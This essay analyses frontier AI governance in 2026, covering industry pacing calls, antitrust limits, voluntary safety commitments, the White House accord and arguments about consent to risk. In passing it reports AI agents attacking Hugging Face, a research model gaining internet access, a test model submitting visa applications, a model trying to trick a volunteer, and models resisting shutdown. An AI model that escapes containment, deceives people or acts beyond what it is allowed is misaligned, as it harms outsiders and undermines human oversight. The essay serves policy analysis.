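On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had 1,324 signatures when Willison (2026) counted them. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety work at Google. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

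The workers described in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately limiting the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they were worried about how the technology was advancing. He said they did not want a pause, but wanted the option to slow down later, with a third party to support it.

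The personal comments beside the statement show some disagreement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

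Amodei went further on 12 September. In an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a similar group of agents, if more capable and no better behaved, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

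Amodei's plan had three steps. Developers would give embedded evaluators continuing access to their work. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did, but Amodei wrote that the limits on progress would need the whole industry to take part. This fits the race argument, because a developer can accept evaluators alone without slowing down much, but could lose its lead if it alone limited its pace.

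According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the other companies answered within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the details needed work but the direction was correct. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026), Altman also promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators, and said it did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

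These people make the decisions that the models describe, so their account of the pressure deserves some weight. But a company that says it would slow down if everyone else did doesn't have to change what it does until the others slow down.

Companies' actions are better evidence, and they are mixed. In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its promise to delay research it considered dangerous, dropping it for cases where the company had no significant lead over a competitor, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). That is close to what Armstrong and colleagues would expect of a company with a rival just behind it. But OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack without waiting for anyone else, and Altman put off its stock market listing beyond 2026, saying that it had too much safety work to do. So developers can slow down alone, at least briefly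 and when their own work has just alarmed them.

Felstead points out that no developer paused after the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month halt, and attributes this to each company's doubt that the others would follow. There is a simpler explanation for at least one of them. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and a company that believed this would have kept going even without rivals.

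### Competition that rewards safety

Anthropic's founders hoped that competition could instead make developers more careful. In what Amodei calls a "race to the top", a developer shows that it can be careful and still succeed commercially, and its rivals have to match it. OpenAI's promise to copy the embedded evaluators is a small example, if OpenAI keeps it.

In the two-developer game, customers can in principle remove the incentive to rush, as a regulator would. Suppose some of them switch from a rushing developer to a careful rival and take more than one point of value with them. The lone rusher's payoff falls from 4 to below 3 and the careful rival's rises from 1 to above 2, so care becomes the better choice even without a penalty.

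This requires customers who can judge how safe a model is and want that safety for themselves. A bank that buys a coding tool will pay for one that doesn't delete its files or leak its data. It gains almost nothing from a model's refusal to help a stranger make a biological weapon, and it can't see whether the developer monitored its agents during internal tests. Competition is therefore likely to improve the safety that benefits buyers, but to do much less to prevent harm to outsiders. Talented employees may push harder for safety than customers do, since they can see what happens inside the company and can leave for a rival, though more than a thousand of them evidently thought this was not enough.

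### Antitrust limits on agreements

A contract between companies to slow down together would be risky under American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. But courts condemn a few kinds without considering the justification, such as agreements among rivals to limit output. A joint pause could fall into this category because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

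Even a court that considered the justification might reject it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who buy nothing from the companies, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out. A company that loses such a case pays three times the damage.

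The legal risk depends on how the agreement is designed. If each developer decides for itself when to pause, there is no agreement for a court to condemn, but its rivals have no assurance that it will pause. An arrangement in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests their models and orders pauses, is easier to defend. A formal pact among the companies carries the most legal risk. Commitments, inspections and punishments for cheating would make such a pact work, but they would also help prove in court that it existed.

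On 3 September 2026, the sponsors of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California urged developers to reach a pacing agreement with each other immediately. They wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. Fifteen days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had already made an illegal agreement, mostly through their public replies to Amodei's essay, and that it would make paid subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down on its own.

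Several executives publicly agreeing with the same essay may not count as an agreement, but the suit illustrates Felstead's point about the cost of finding out whether it does.

The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most antitrust specialists also seem to oppose an exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published answers from a panel of experts, most of whom rejected a formal exemption. Several of these wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors would be the natural place for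 such an explanation, but the agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024 and only began asking for views on new ones in February 2026, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*.

The obstacle posed by antitrust law is easy to exaggerate. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an antitrust exemption suggests. For antitrust purposes, sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour is very different from agreeing when to release the next model.

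Antitrust law partly supports the race argument, because it makes a private pact between developers legally risky but does not treat a company that obeys a statute as conspiring with its competitors. Felstead argues that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required every developer to stop at a specified level of danger. Subscribers could still complain that they were getting slower improvements for the same money. Congress would have to decide that the safety was worth it, and a legislature is better placed to make that decision than four companies.

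### Companies that worry and keep racing

Dave Karpf, who has long studied technology executives' manifestos, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he also grants that Amodei is sincere. But Karpf observes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and concludes that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". David Sacks, a former Trump official, made a similar point when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

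In the two-developer game, a company that sincerely prefers a world where everyone is careful will still rush until a rule binds its rival. It can therefore ask for a rule while racing without being hypocritical, just as a driver can ask for a speed limit while keeping up with traffic. But this defense also excuses insincere companies, because a company that only pretended to want a rule would behave in exactly the same way.

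The size of a developer's lead is a partial test of whether competition keeps it from slowing down. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a close rival sacrifices safety, but a leader far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win. If Anthropic is as far ahead as Karpf's description might suggest, it has room to slow down somewhat by itself. If its rivals are only weeks behind, it has a better excuse for not doing so. Outsiders can't easily tell how large the lead is, because the most important models are often unreleased.

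Karpf also proposes a common rule, but one that the industry does not write. He points out that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires the banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a developer invites in lack this government backing, and he expects many of them to apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check.

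## Whether developers can police themselves

Suppose a developer had no rivals and had to pay for all the harm it caused. It would still be judging its own work. The argument from conflict of interest starts there:

1. A developer knows more about its model than anyone outside the company.
2. It earns money by releasing the model and loses money by holding it back.
3. It writes the safety rules for the model, decides whether the model meets them, and can change them.
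4. People with a stake in a decision tend to favour their own side, even when they try to be fair.
5. So someone without that stake should write the rules, or at least apply them.

In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them". It still wants developers' expertise to inform those rules.

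The fourth step does not require dishonesty. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of people the same file on a road accident, made one person the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and offered a bonus for correctly guessing what a judge would award. Plaintiffs guessed much higher than defendants, and 28% of the pairs failed to reach a settlement. When people learned which side they were on only after reading the file, the failure rate fell to 6%. Lying about the guess would have cost them money, so the two sides had probably read the evidence differently.

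A developer's staff read their test results knowing which answer allows a release. They also have reasons to want a safe model, including their reputation and their own lives, so the bias toward release may matter only in close cases, but safety tests on frontier models produce many of these.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more joined in September, and Apple joined the following year. Their commitments included testing models before release with help from outsiders, sharing information about dangers, reporting publicly on what their models could do, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. O'Brien and Miller reported that the announcement gave no detail about who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

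Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their commitments, so two years later Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did part of this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

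These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it got a zero, even though there are good reasons to keep security details from potential thieves. Some of the 16 companies hardly develop models at all. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because a company got credit for a safety test it would have run anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, which would resolve at least some of these problems.

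The July version also covered only models more powerful than any yet released by anyone, so a company had no obligation to the White House to test weaker ones. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own most powerful one.

Companies then made more demanding promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 of them agreed to publish safety frameworks before another summit in Paris the following February. Each framework was to define the risks that the company would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. Only three of the companies had already published a framework when they signed, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counts the other 13 as new to the idea.

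By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve companies had published a safety framework, so at least four of the original 16 signatories had not. They faced no consequences. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing detailed safety information about it. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and no independent body existed to decide who was right.

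### What the safety frameworks commit developers to

The twelve frameworks best show what developers will promise when they write the terms themselves. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

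SaferAI both designed the criteria and scored the companies, and an industry a few years old was bound to look bad beside nuclear power. A better comparison is with what other developers already do. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the best practices together would earn 75% and the median company got 20%. Appointing a risk officer or setting up an internal audit requires no scientific breakthrough, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

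Several of the other gaps concern what a company will do when following a safety rule would cost it money. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development, and they leave unclear who has the final say. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. A reader therefore can't predict what a company will do or show afterwards that it broke a commitment.

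Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI 83%, but Stelling and colleagues gave no framework more than 34%. The scores differ because the first study measured whether companies had kept some rather easy promises, and the second measured how good their promises were.

Some developers also measure the danger of a new model against what competitors have already released. A model that adds nothing to what criminals can already get does little extra harm, but small increases in risk can add up. Suppose every developer will release a model if it adds no more than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster. After ten releases, the chance could have risen by five points without anyone breaking a rule. A fixed limit of one point on the total increase from the whole industry would have stopped the third release.

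The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, publishes a broader rating that covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest grade awarded, a C+, and gave none of the eight companies more than a D for preparing against existential harm. The institute is a critic of the industry, so its grades deserve some caution. But both it and SaferAI put Anthropic at or near the top and found even the leaders weak on preventing a loss of control.

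### How developers have rewritten their frameworks

A developer can revise its framework whenever it likes. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In May 2025 the company narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to protect model weights against certain sophisticated insiders. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. In February 2026 it narrowed the promise to pause, excluding cases in which it had no significant lead over a competitor.

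Anthropic reasoned that the world may end up less safe if careful developers stop while careless ones continue. That could well be true, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when keeping it would let a competitor get ahead.

OpenAI made a similar exception in April 2025, when it revised its framework to let it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would have to confirm that the danger had really changed and say publicly that it was relaxing the requirements. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Under these clauses, one reckless competitor could lead several companies to loosen their rules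 at once.

Some of the changes have strengthened the frameworks. Google added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers in September 2025, along with models that might resist being shut down. Anthropic's 2026 revision committed the company to publishing regular reports on risk. Rules for a technology that changes this fast have to change too, and a framework left as it was in 2023 would be of little use now. But an outsider often can't tell an improvement from a retreat. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that appeared to have weakened without clear justification. A log of changes, with reasons, would take little work to keep and, as they point out, would make the difference visible.

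ARI cites this backsliding as a reason for independent standards. The record partly supports this, since it shows that developers will weaken a promise to pause when keeping it would put them at a competitive disadvantage. But both the conflict-of-interest argument and the race argument predict this behavior, so the revisions alone are not evidence for one over the other.

### The White House accord

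The accord of 29 September 2026 is the most prominent attempt so far to make self-policing work in the United States. Trump signed it with six executives: Amodei of Anthropic, Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign it.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the document at length. It begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and then sets out four layers of control:

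1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
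4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company acts on them.

The accord includes a clause about models breaking into systems. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that three of the six signatories had recently disclosed such incidents.

The accord's design is sensible and resembles the way banks organise their own risk control, with one group managing a risk, another checking it, and auditors reporting to the board. But banks also answer to a supervisor who can fine them, and the accord has no equivalent. Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. Trump's phrase "morally binding" has no settled legal meaning, and American courts do not generally enforce promises that rest on moral obligation alone. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business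 practices, could in principle act against a company that misled consumers about its safety commitments, but Trump named only the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI.

CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that he also called the accord "almost like a constitution". A constitution usually divides power between bodies that can't simply dismiss one another, but all four layers here answer to one company.

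The original text had no dates. Stan lists the deadlines that the companies agreed on with the administration's AI task force in December. By 31 December, each company is to hire an auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Each company is therefore due to hire its auditor before its standards are due, and it sets those standards itself. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, nobody has announced what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

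The task force may still lead to firmer oversight. One of its leaders is building a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches and misbehaving models, and its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, as Stan reported in October. Outsiders cannot use the government's framework for evaluating models to check on the companies, because it is unpublished. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune (2026).

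The signatories disagreed with the White House about how much they had done. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called the accord a start. David Sacks, then advising Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside security warnings from their own staff months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. According to Duball's summary, the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives pressed for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. If staff raised the danger and managers in a hurry overruled them, the missing monitoring is harder to see as a plain mistake. OpenAI had the knowledge that step one of the argument attributes to it, but that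 knowledge did not affect the decision.

An internal team like the one in the accord's second layer might have helped if it could stop a test over an executive's objection. The accord requires companies to "empower" the team but doesn't define what powers it would have.

AI companies are still making new voluntary pledges. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles. The principles commit developers to AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control. LaCasse could not establish whether the ten principles bind anyone. They are also vaguer than the 2023 commitments, and it would be very hard to score a company on a principle such as human dignity.

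### Boards, trusts and ethics councils

Some companies have tried to solve the problem by giving power to a group of people inside the company who do not profit from it. How useful such a group is depends a good deal on who can remove its members.

| Body | What it could do | Who could remove its members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's external council, 2019 | Give advice | Google |
| OpenAI's non-profit board, 2023 | Dismiss the chief executive | On paper, only the board itself |
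| OpenAI Foundation's board, since October 2025 | Appoint and remove the company's directors, and halt a release through a safety committee | The board itself |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect some of the company's directors | The trustees choose their successors, but a large majority of shareholders can change the trust |
| Board committees under the 2026 accord | Receive reports and see that the company fixes problems | The rest of the board, or the shareholders |

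Google announced its council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, in March 2019. It had eight members and was due to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google closed the council nine days after announcing it. Because the council never met, its closure is little evidence of how Google would have responded to unwelcome advice about its products, but it does show how easily a company can abolish a body that exists only with its permission.

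OpenAI's board looked far stronger because a non-profit controlled the company, most of its directors held no shares, and no investor could vote them out. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered to hire them. Altman returned in less than a week, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

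Sam Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 is weaker evidence that commercial interests beat safety oversight than people often claim. The board barely explained its decision, and a law firm that later reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. OpenAI commissioned that review, so its finding is not conclusive either. The episode does show that legal power over a company is not enough if its staff and funding can go elsewhere. A government regulator is less exposed to this threat, because employees who move to another company in the same country stay under the same regulator.

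Under OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation, a foundation appoints the directors of the business, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release. When the change took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, so they were largely supervising themselves. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety conditions in return for not opposing the reorganisation, and they can enforce those conditions in court. The arrangement therefore combines self-policing with outside enforcement, which probably makes it stronger.

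The trustees of Anthropic's trust have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. The company called the shareholders' power to change the trust a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. That power is prudent, since nobody had tried such a trust at this scale, but it leaves final authority with people who do have a financial stake.

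Anthropic is also a public-benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's business. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose in its charter. This protects directors who put safety first from shareholders who want more profit, but it doesn't require directors to do so. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balance. Owners can also drop the status, as Musk's xAI did with a similar status in 2024.

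The same test raises a problem for the accord. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace any director on the committee that is supposed to oversee the company's models.

### The case for self-policing

Supporters and critics of self-policing both start from the fact that developers know their models best. Trump made this point after the signing when he said it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. But the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack produced a detailed account within days. A company or a law can give outsiders the access they lack, but outsiders can't easily acquire the daily familiarity of the people who train a model and may notice something odd before any test picks it up.

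The better argument for letting developers police themselves is that they can act quickly. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, Axios reported. On 20 September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, that its strongest models keep testing the barriers, and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also began to require written safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use.

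No law required any of this. An agency that had to give notice, hear objections and defend its decision in court would have taken much longer, although a government can also act overnight, as the export-control letter to Anthropic in June shows. The pauses slowed OpenAI down in a close race, so they count against the crudest version of the conflict-of-interest argument, that a company never gives up money for safety.

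These events are less reassuring about the company's judgement. The September incident came two months after the Hugging Face attack, so the first round of repairs had not been enough. OpenAI alone decided that eleven days were enough before restarting, and it may have been right. Under the conflict-of-interest argument, the decision to restart is the most worrying one, because by then the alarm has faded and the drawbacks of waiting have grown.

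Self-policing has also produced ideas that governments later used. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published safety frameworks before any law required them, and lawmakers in California and the European Union then built requirements around such documents. A legislature writing rules in 2023 without these examples would probably have written worse ones.

The accord's defenders welcome it in roughly this spirit. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. City Journal goes further and presents self-regulation as the most promising route to sensible measures. It compares today's anxiety about AI to a writer's complaint in 1881 that the railways had outgrown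 the government. That comparison can also support the case for external regulation, since Congress created a federal commission to regulate the railways six years later.

On the other side, Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stresses the need to ensure that developers' decisions serve the public interest. He formerly chaired the Federal Communications Commission and has experience regulating companies that know more than their regulator.

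Developers could police themselves collectively. A proposal in Lawfare would create an industry body like the one American stockbrokers run, which writes binding rules that the government must approve and can change. Developers would still supply the expertise, but a company could no longer relax its own rules just before a release.

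## Consent to risk, and limits that no benefit may override

Even if an industry body wrote excellent safety rules and every developer followed them, some risk of disaster would remain, and the people exposed to it would not have agreed to it. Neither the volunteer whom Mythos 5 tried to trick in July 2026 nor Hugging Face had agreed to a security test. Many supporters of binding oversight think imposing risk on people without their consent is wrong in itself, even if the expected benefits of AI exceed the expected harm.

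The argument from consent depends on the claims that exposing people to a grave risk normally requires their agreement, or a fair arrangement that can replace it, and that AI developers have neither.

### When one person may endanger another

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick started from strong individual rights, under which nobody may damage your body or property without your consent. He asked why people may not do the damage and pay for it afterwards. Part of his answer was that if anyone could break your arm as long as they paid you, you would dread it however much they paid, and if it never happened you would get nothing for the dread. He also thought the payment would usually be unfair, because compensation that only makes up for the loss leaves the whole gain with the person who did the damage, whereas someone who is asked first can bargain for a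 share.

Risk makes rights harder to apply. Almost everything people do has some small chance of hurting someone, and Nozick saw that a theory of rights does not specify how small that chance must be for an act to be permissible. He would let a society forbid some dangerous activities if it compensated people whom the ban disadvantaged in ordinary life, such as someone with epilepsy who may not drive. A developer would have a weak claim to such compensation, because training frontier models is hardly part of ordinary life. Nor could the developer compensate the public for existential harm, because nobody would be left to receive the payment.

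The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson begins *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) with a presumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. Modern life would be impossible if that right had no exceptions, so Hansson allows a person to be exposed to a risk when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Large total benefits do not justify the exposure if they all go to other people.

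A third approach, contractualism, comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this view, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person's objection counts separately, so a million small conveniences do not together outweigh one death. Scanlon's successors disagree about what this means for risk. Some consider the objection of the person who eventually dies, which is enormous. Elizabeth Ashford pointed out in 2003 that this would rule out air travel, because sooner or later a falling aircraft will kill somebody on the ground. Others, including Johann Frick in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), consider each person's prospects beforehand, so a tiny chance of death can be worth accepting for the benefits of flying.

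### Driving, a factory and a gamble

Just under 40,000 people died on American roads in 2024, or about one person in 8,600. Pedestrians never explicitly agreed to this risk, but driving comes fairly close to passing Hansson's test. Most people who face the danger also use the roads, and even those who never drive eat food delivered by lorry. Drivers need a licence and insurance. The system is still unfair to some people, such as a child who lives beside a motorway.

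A factory upstream is harder to justify because its neighbours bear most of the harm and get little of the profit. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), neighbours sued a cement works near Albany over dust and vibration. New York's highest court let the works keep running if it paid the neighbours $185,000 for permanent damage. They had not agreed to the price, and a dissenting judge objected that the court was licensing a continuing wrong. But the damage was limited, everyone knew who the victims were, and a court, not the company, set the payment.

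Suppose a billionaire owns a machine with a 99.9% chance of giving each of a city's million residents $100,000, and a 0.1% chance of killing them all. The expected loss is 1,000 lives. At $10 million per life, close to the figures American agencies use, that is $10 billion, against an expected gain of almost $100 billion. The billionaire switches the machine on one night without telling anyone, and the residents wake up richer.

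Most people would say the billionaire had wronged the residents anyway. Contractualists who look only at people's prospects beforehand have trouble explaining why, because the odds were good for each resident. American loggers accept about the same chance of death every year for much less extra pay, but they chose their job. Unlike driving, the gamble would also kill everyone together if it failed, leaving nobody to compensate and no city to learn from the mistake.

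Frontier AI is like driving in that most people could benefit from it, but as in the billionaire's gamble, a few people decide and the worst outcome would reach everyone at once. Which similarity matters more depends largely on the odds of catastrophe, which nobody knows. Someone who puts them at one in a billion can consistently treat AI as an ordinary technology and still object to the billionaire's gamble.

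### Objections to requiring consent

If Anthropic and OpenAI need the public's permission to develop frontier AI, it seems that Henry Ford also needed it to sell cars. Cars were on the streets before driving licences and compulsory insurance were introduced, and pedestrians did not get to vote on whether to allow cars. Early aircraft and power lines also endangered people who had not agreed to the risk.

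The fair arrangements around driving could come after cars were already in use because one early car could do only local damage, so governments had time to count the accidents and write rules. This reply works, but it narrows the argument to a case for asking permission before steps that nobody could reverse. It gives little reason to ask before each new chatbot.

Taken literally, a requirement of consent would give each of eight billion people a veto, so one person could stop a vaccine factory. Contractualists avoid this by asking what people could reasonably reject, whatever they actually say. But a developer can always claim that the public would agree if it understood. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin remarked that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a weaker form of an actual one.

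Democratic approval is a more practical substitute. When a parliament votes on whether to allow nuclear power, for example, the losers accept the result because they had a say and can try to reverse it. But an outvoted person has not consented, so the argument becomes one about legitimacy, meaning who has the authority to accept a risk on everyone's behalf. A national vote also leaves people out. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, but about 96% of the world's population lives elsewhere, and future generations can't vote at all.

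Developers can reply that an elected government has already decided. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. That is a legitimate position for a president, and part of the complaint that nobody asked the public is really disagreement with what its representatives decided. Still, Congress has never voted on whether companies may build systems that people might be unable to control, and its inaction carries less authority than a vote to allow them would.

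The people who would gain from AI have claims as well. A patient with an incurable disease may die because a cure came two years late, and that complaint is as serious as anyone's. Many philosophers hold that the duty not to endanger people is stronger than the duty to help them, which would favour the bystander over the patient. Others doubt that the difference should matter much when the numbers are large. The patient and the bystander are often the same person, who might well accept some risk for a cure. The consent argument doesn't settle whether that person would accept it, but it does require someone to ask patients as well as bystanders.

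A signatory of the 2025 superintelligence statement argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that, without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. One remedy short of stopping, based on Hansson's test, is to share the benefits more widely. That would reduce the unfairness, but people would still have no choice about the risk.

### What Americans tell pollsters

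Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were unsure. AP-NORC, a polling centre that recruits its panel by random sampling, got almost the same result from 2,140 adults in September. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Democrats were more worried than Republicans (76% to 54%). About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

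Support for regulation is also broad. In March, 74% of respondents told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. Given a choice in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% wanted strict regulation because of the risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Using AI does not seem to mean approving of how it is going, since 48% of daily users in that survey were worried about it.

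The evidence on superintelligence is weaker because most of it comes from one campaigning organisation, the Future of Life Institute. The institute published a survey of 2,000 adults taken in autumn 2025. Fortune (2025) reported its main finding as 64% agreeing that superintelligence should not be developed until it is provably safe and controllable. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025), which gives the full results, shows that this figure combines about 30% who thought superhuman AI should never be developed with about 34% who wanted to wait until it was safe. Another 16% were content with normal business development or faster, including 5% who wanted it "as quickly as possible".

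The institute's president, Max Tegmark, used that last figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes people who would let companies carry on as usual and people who had no clear view.

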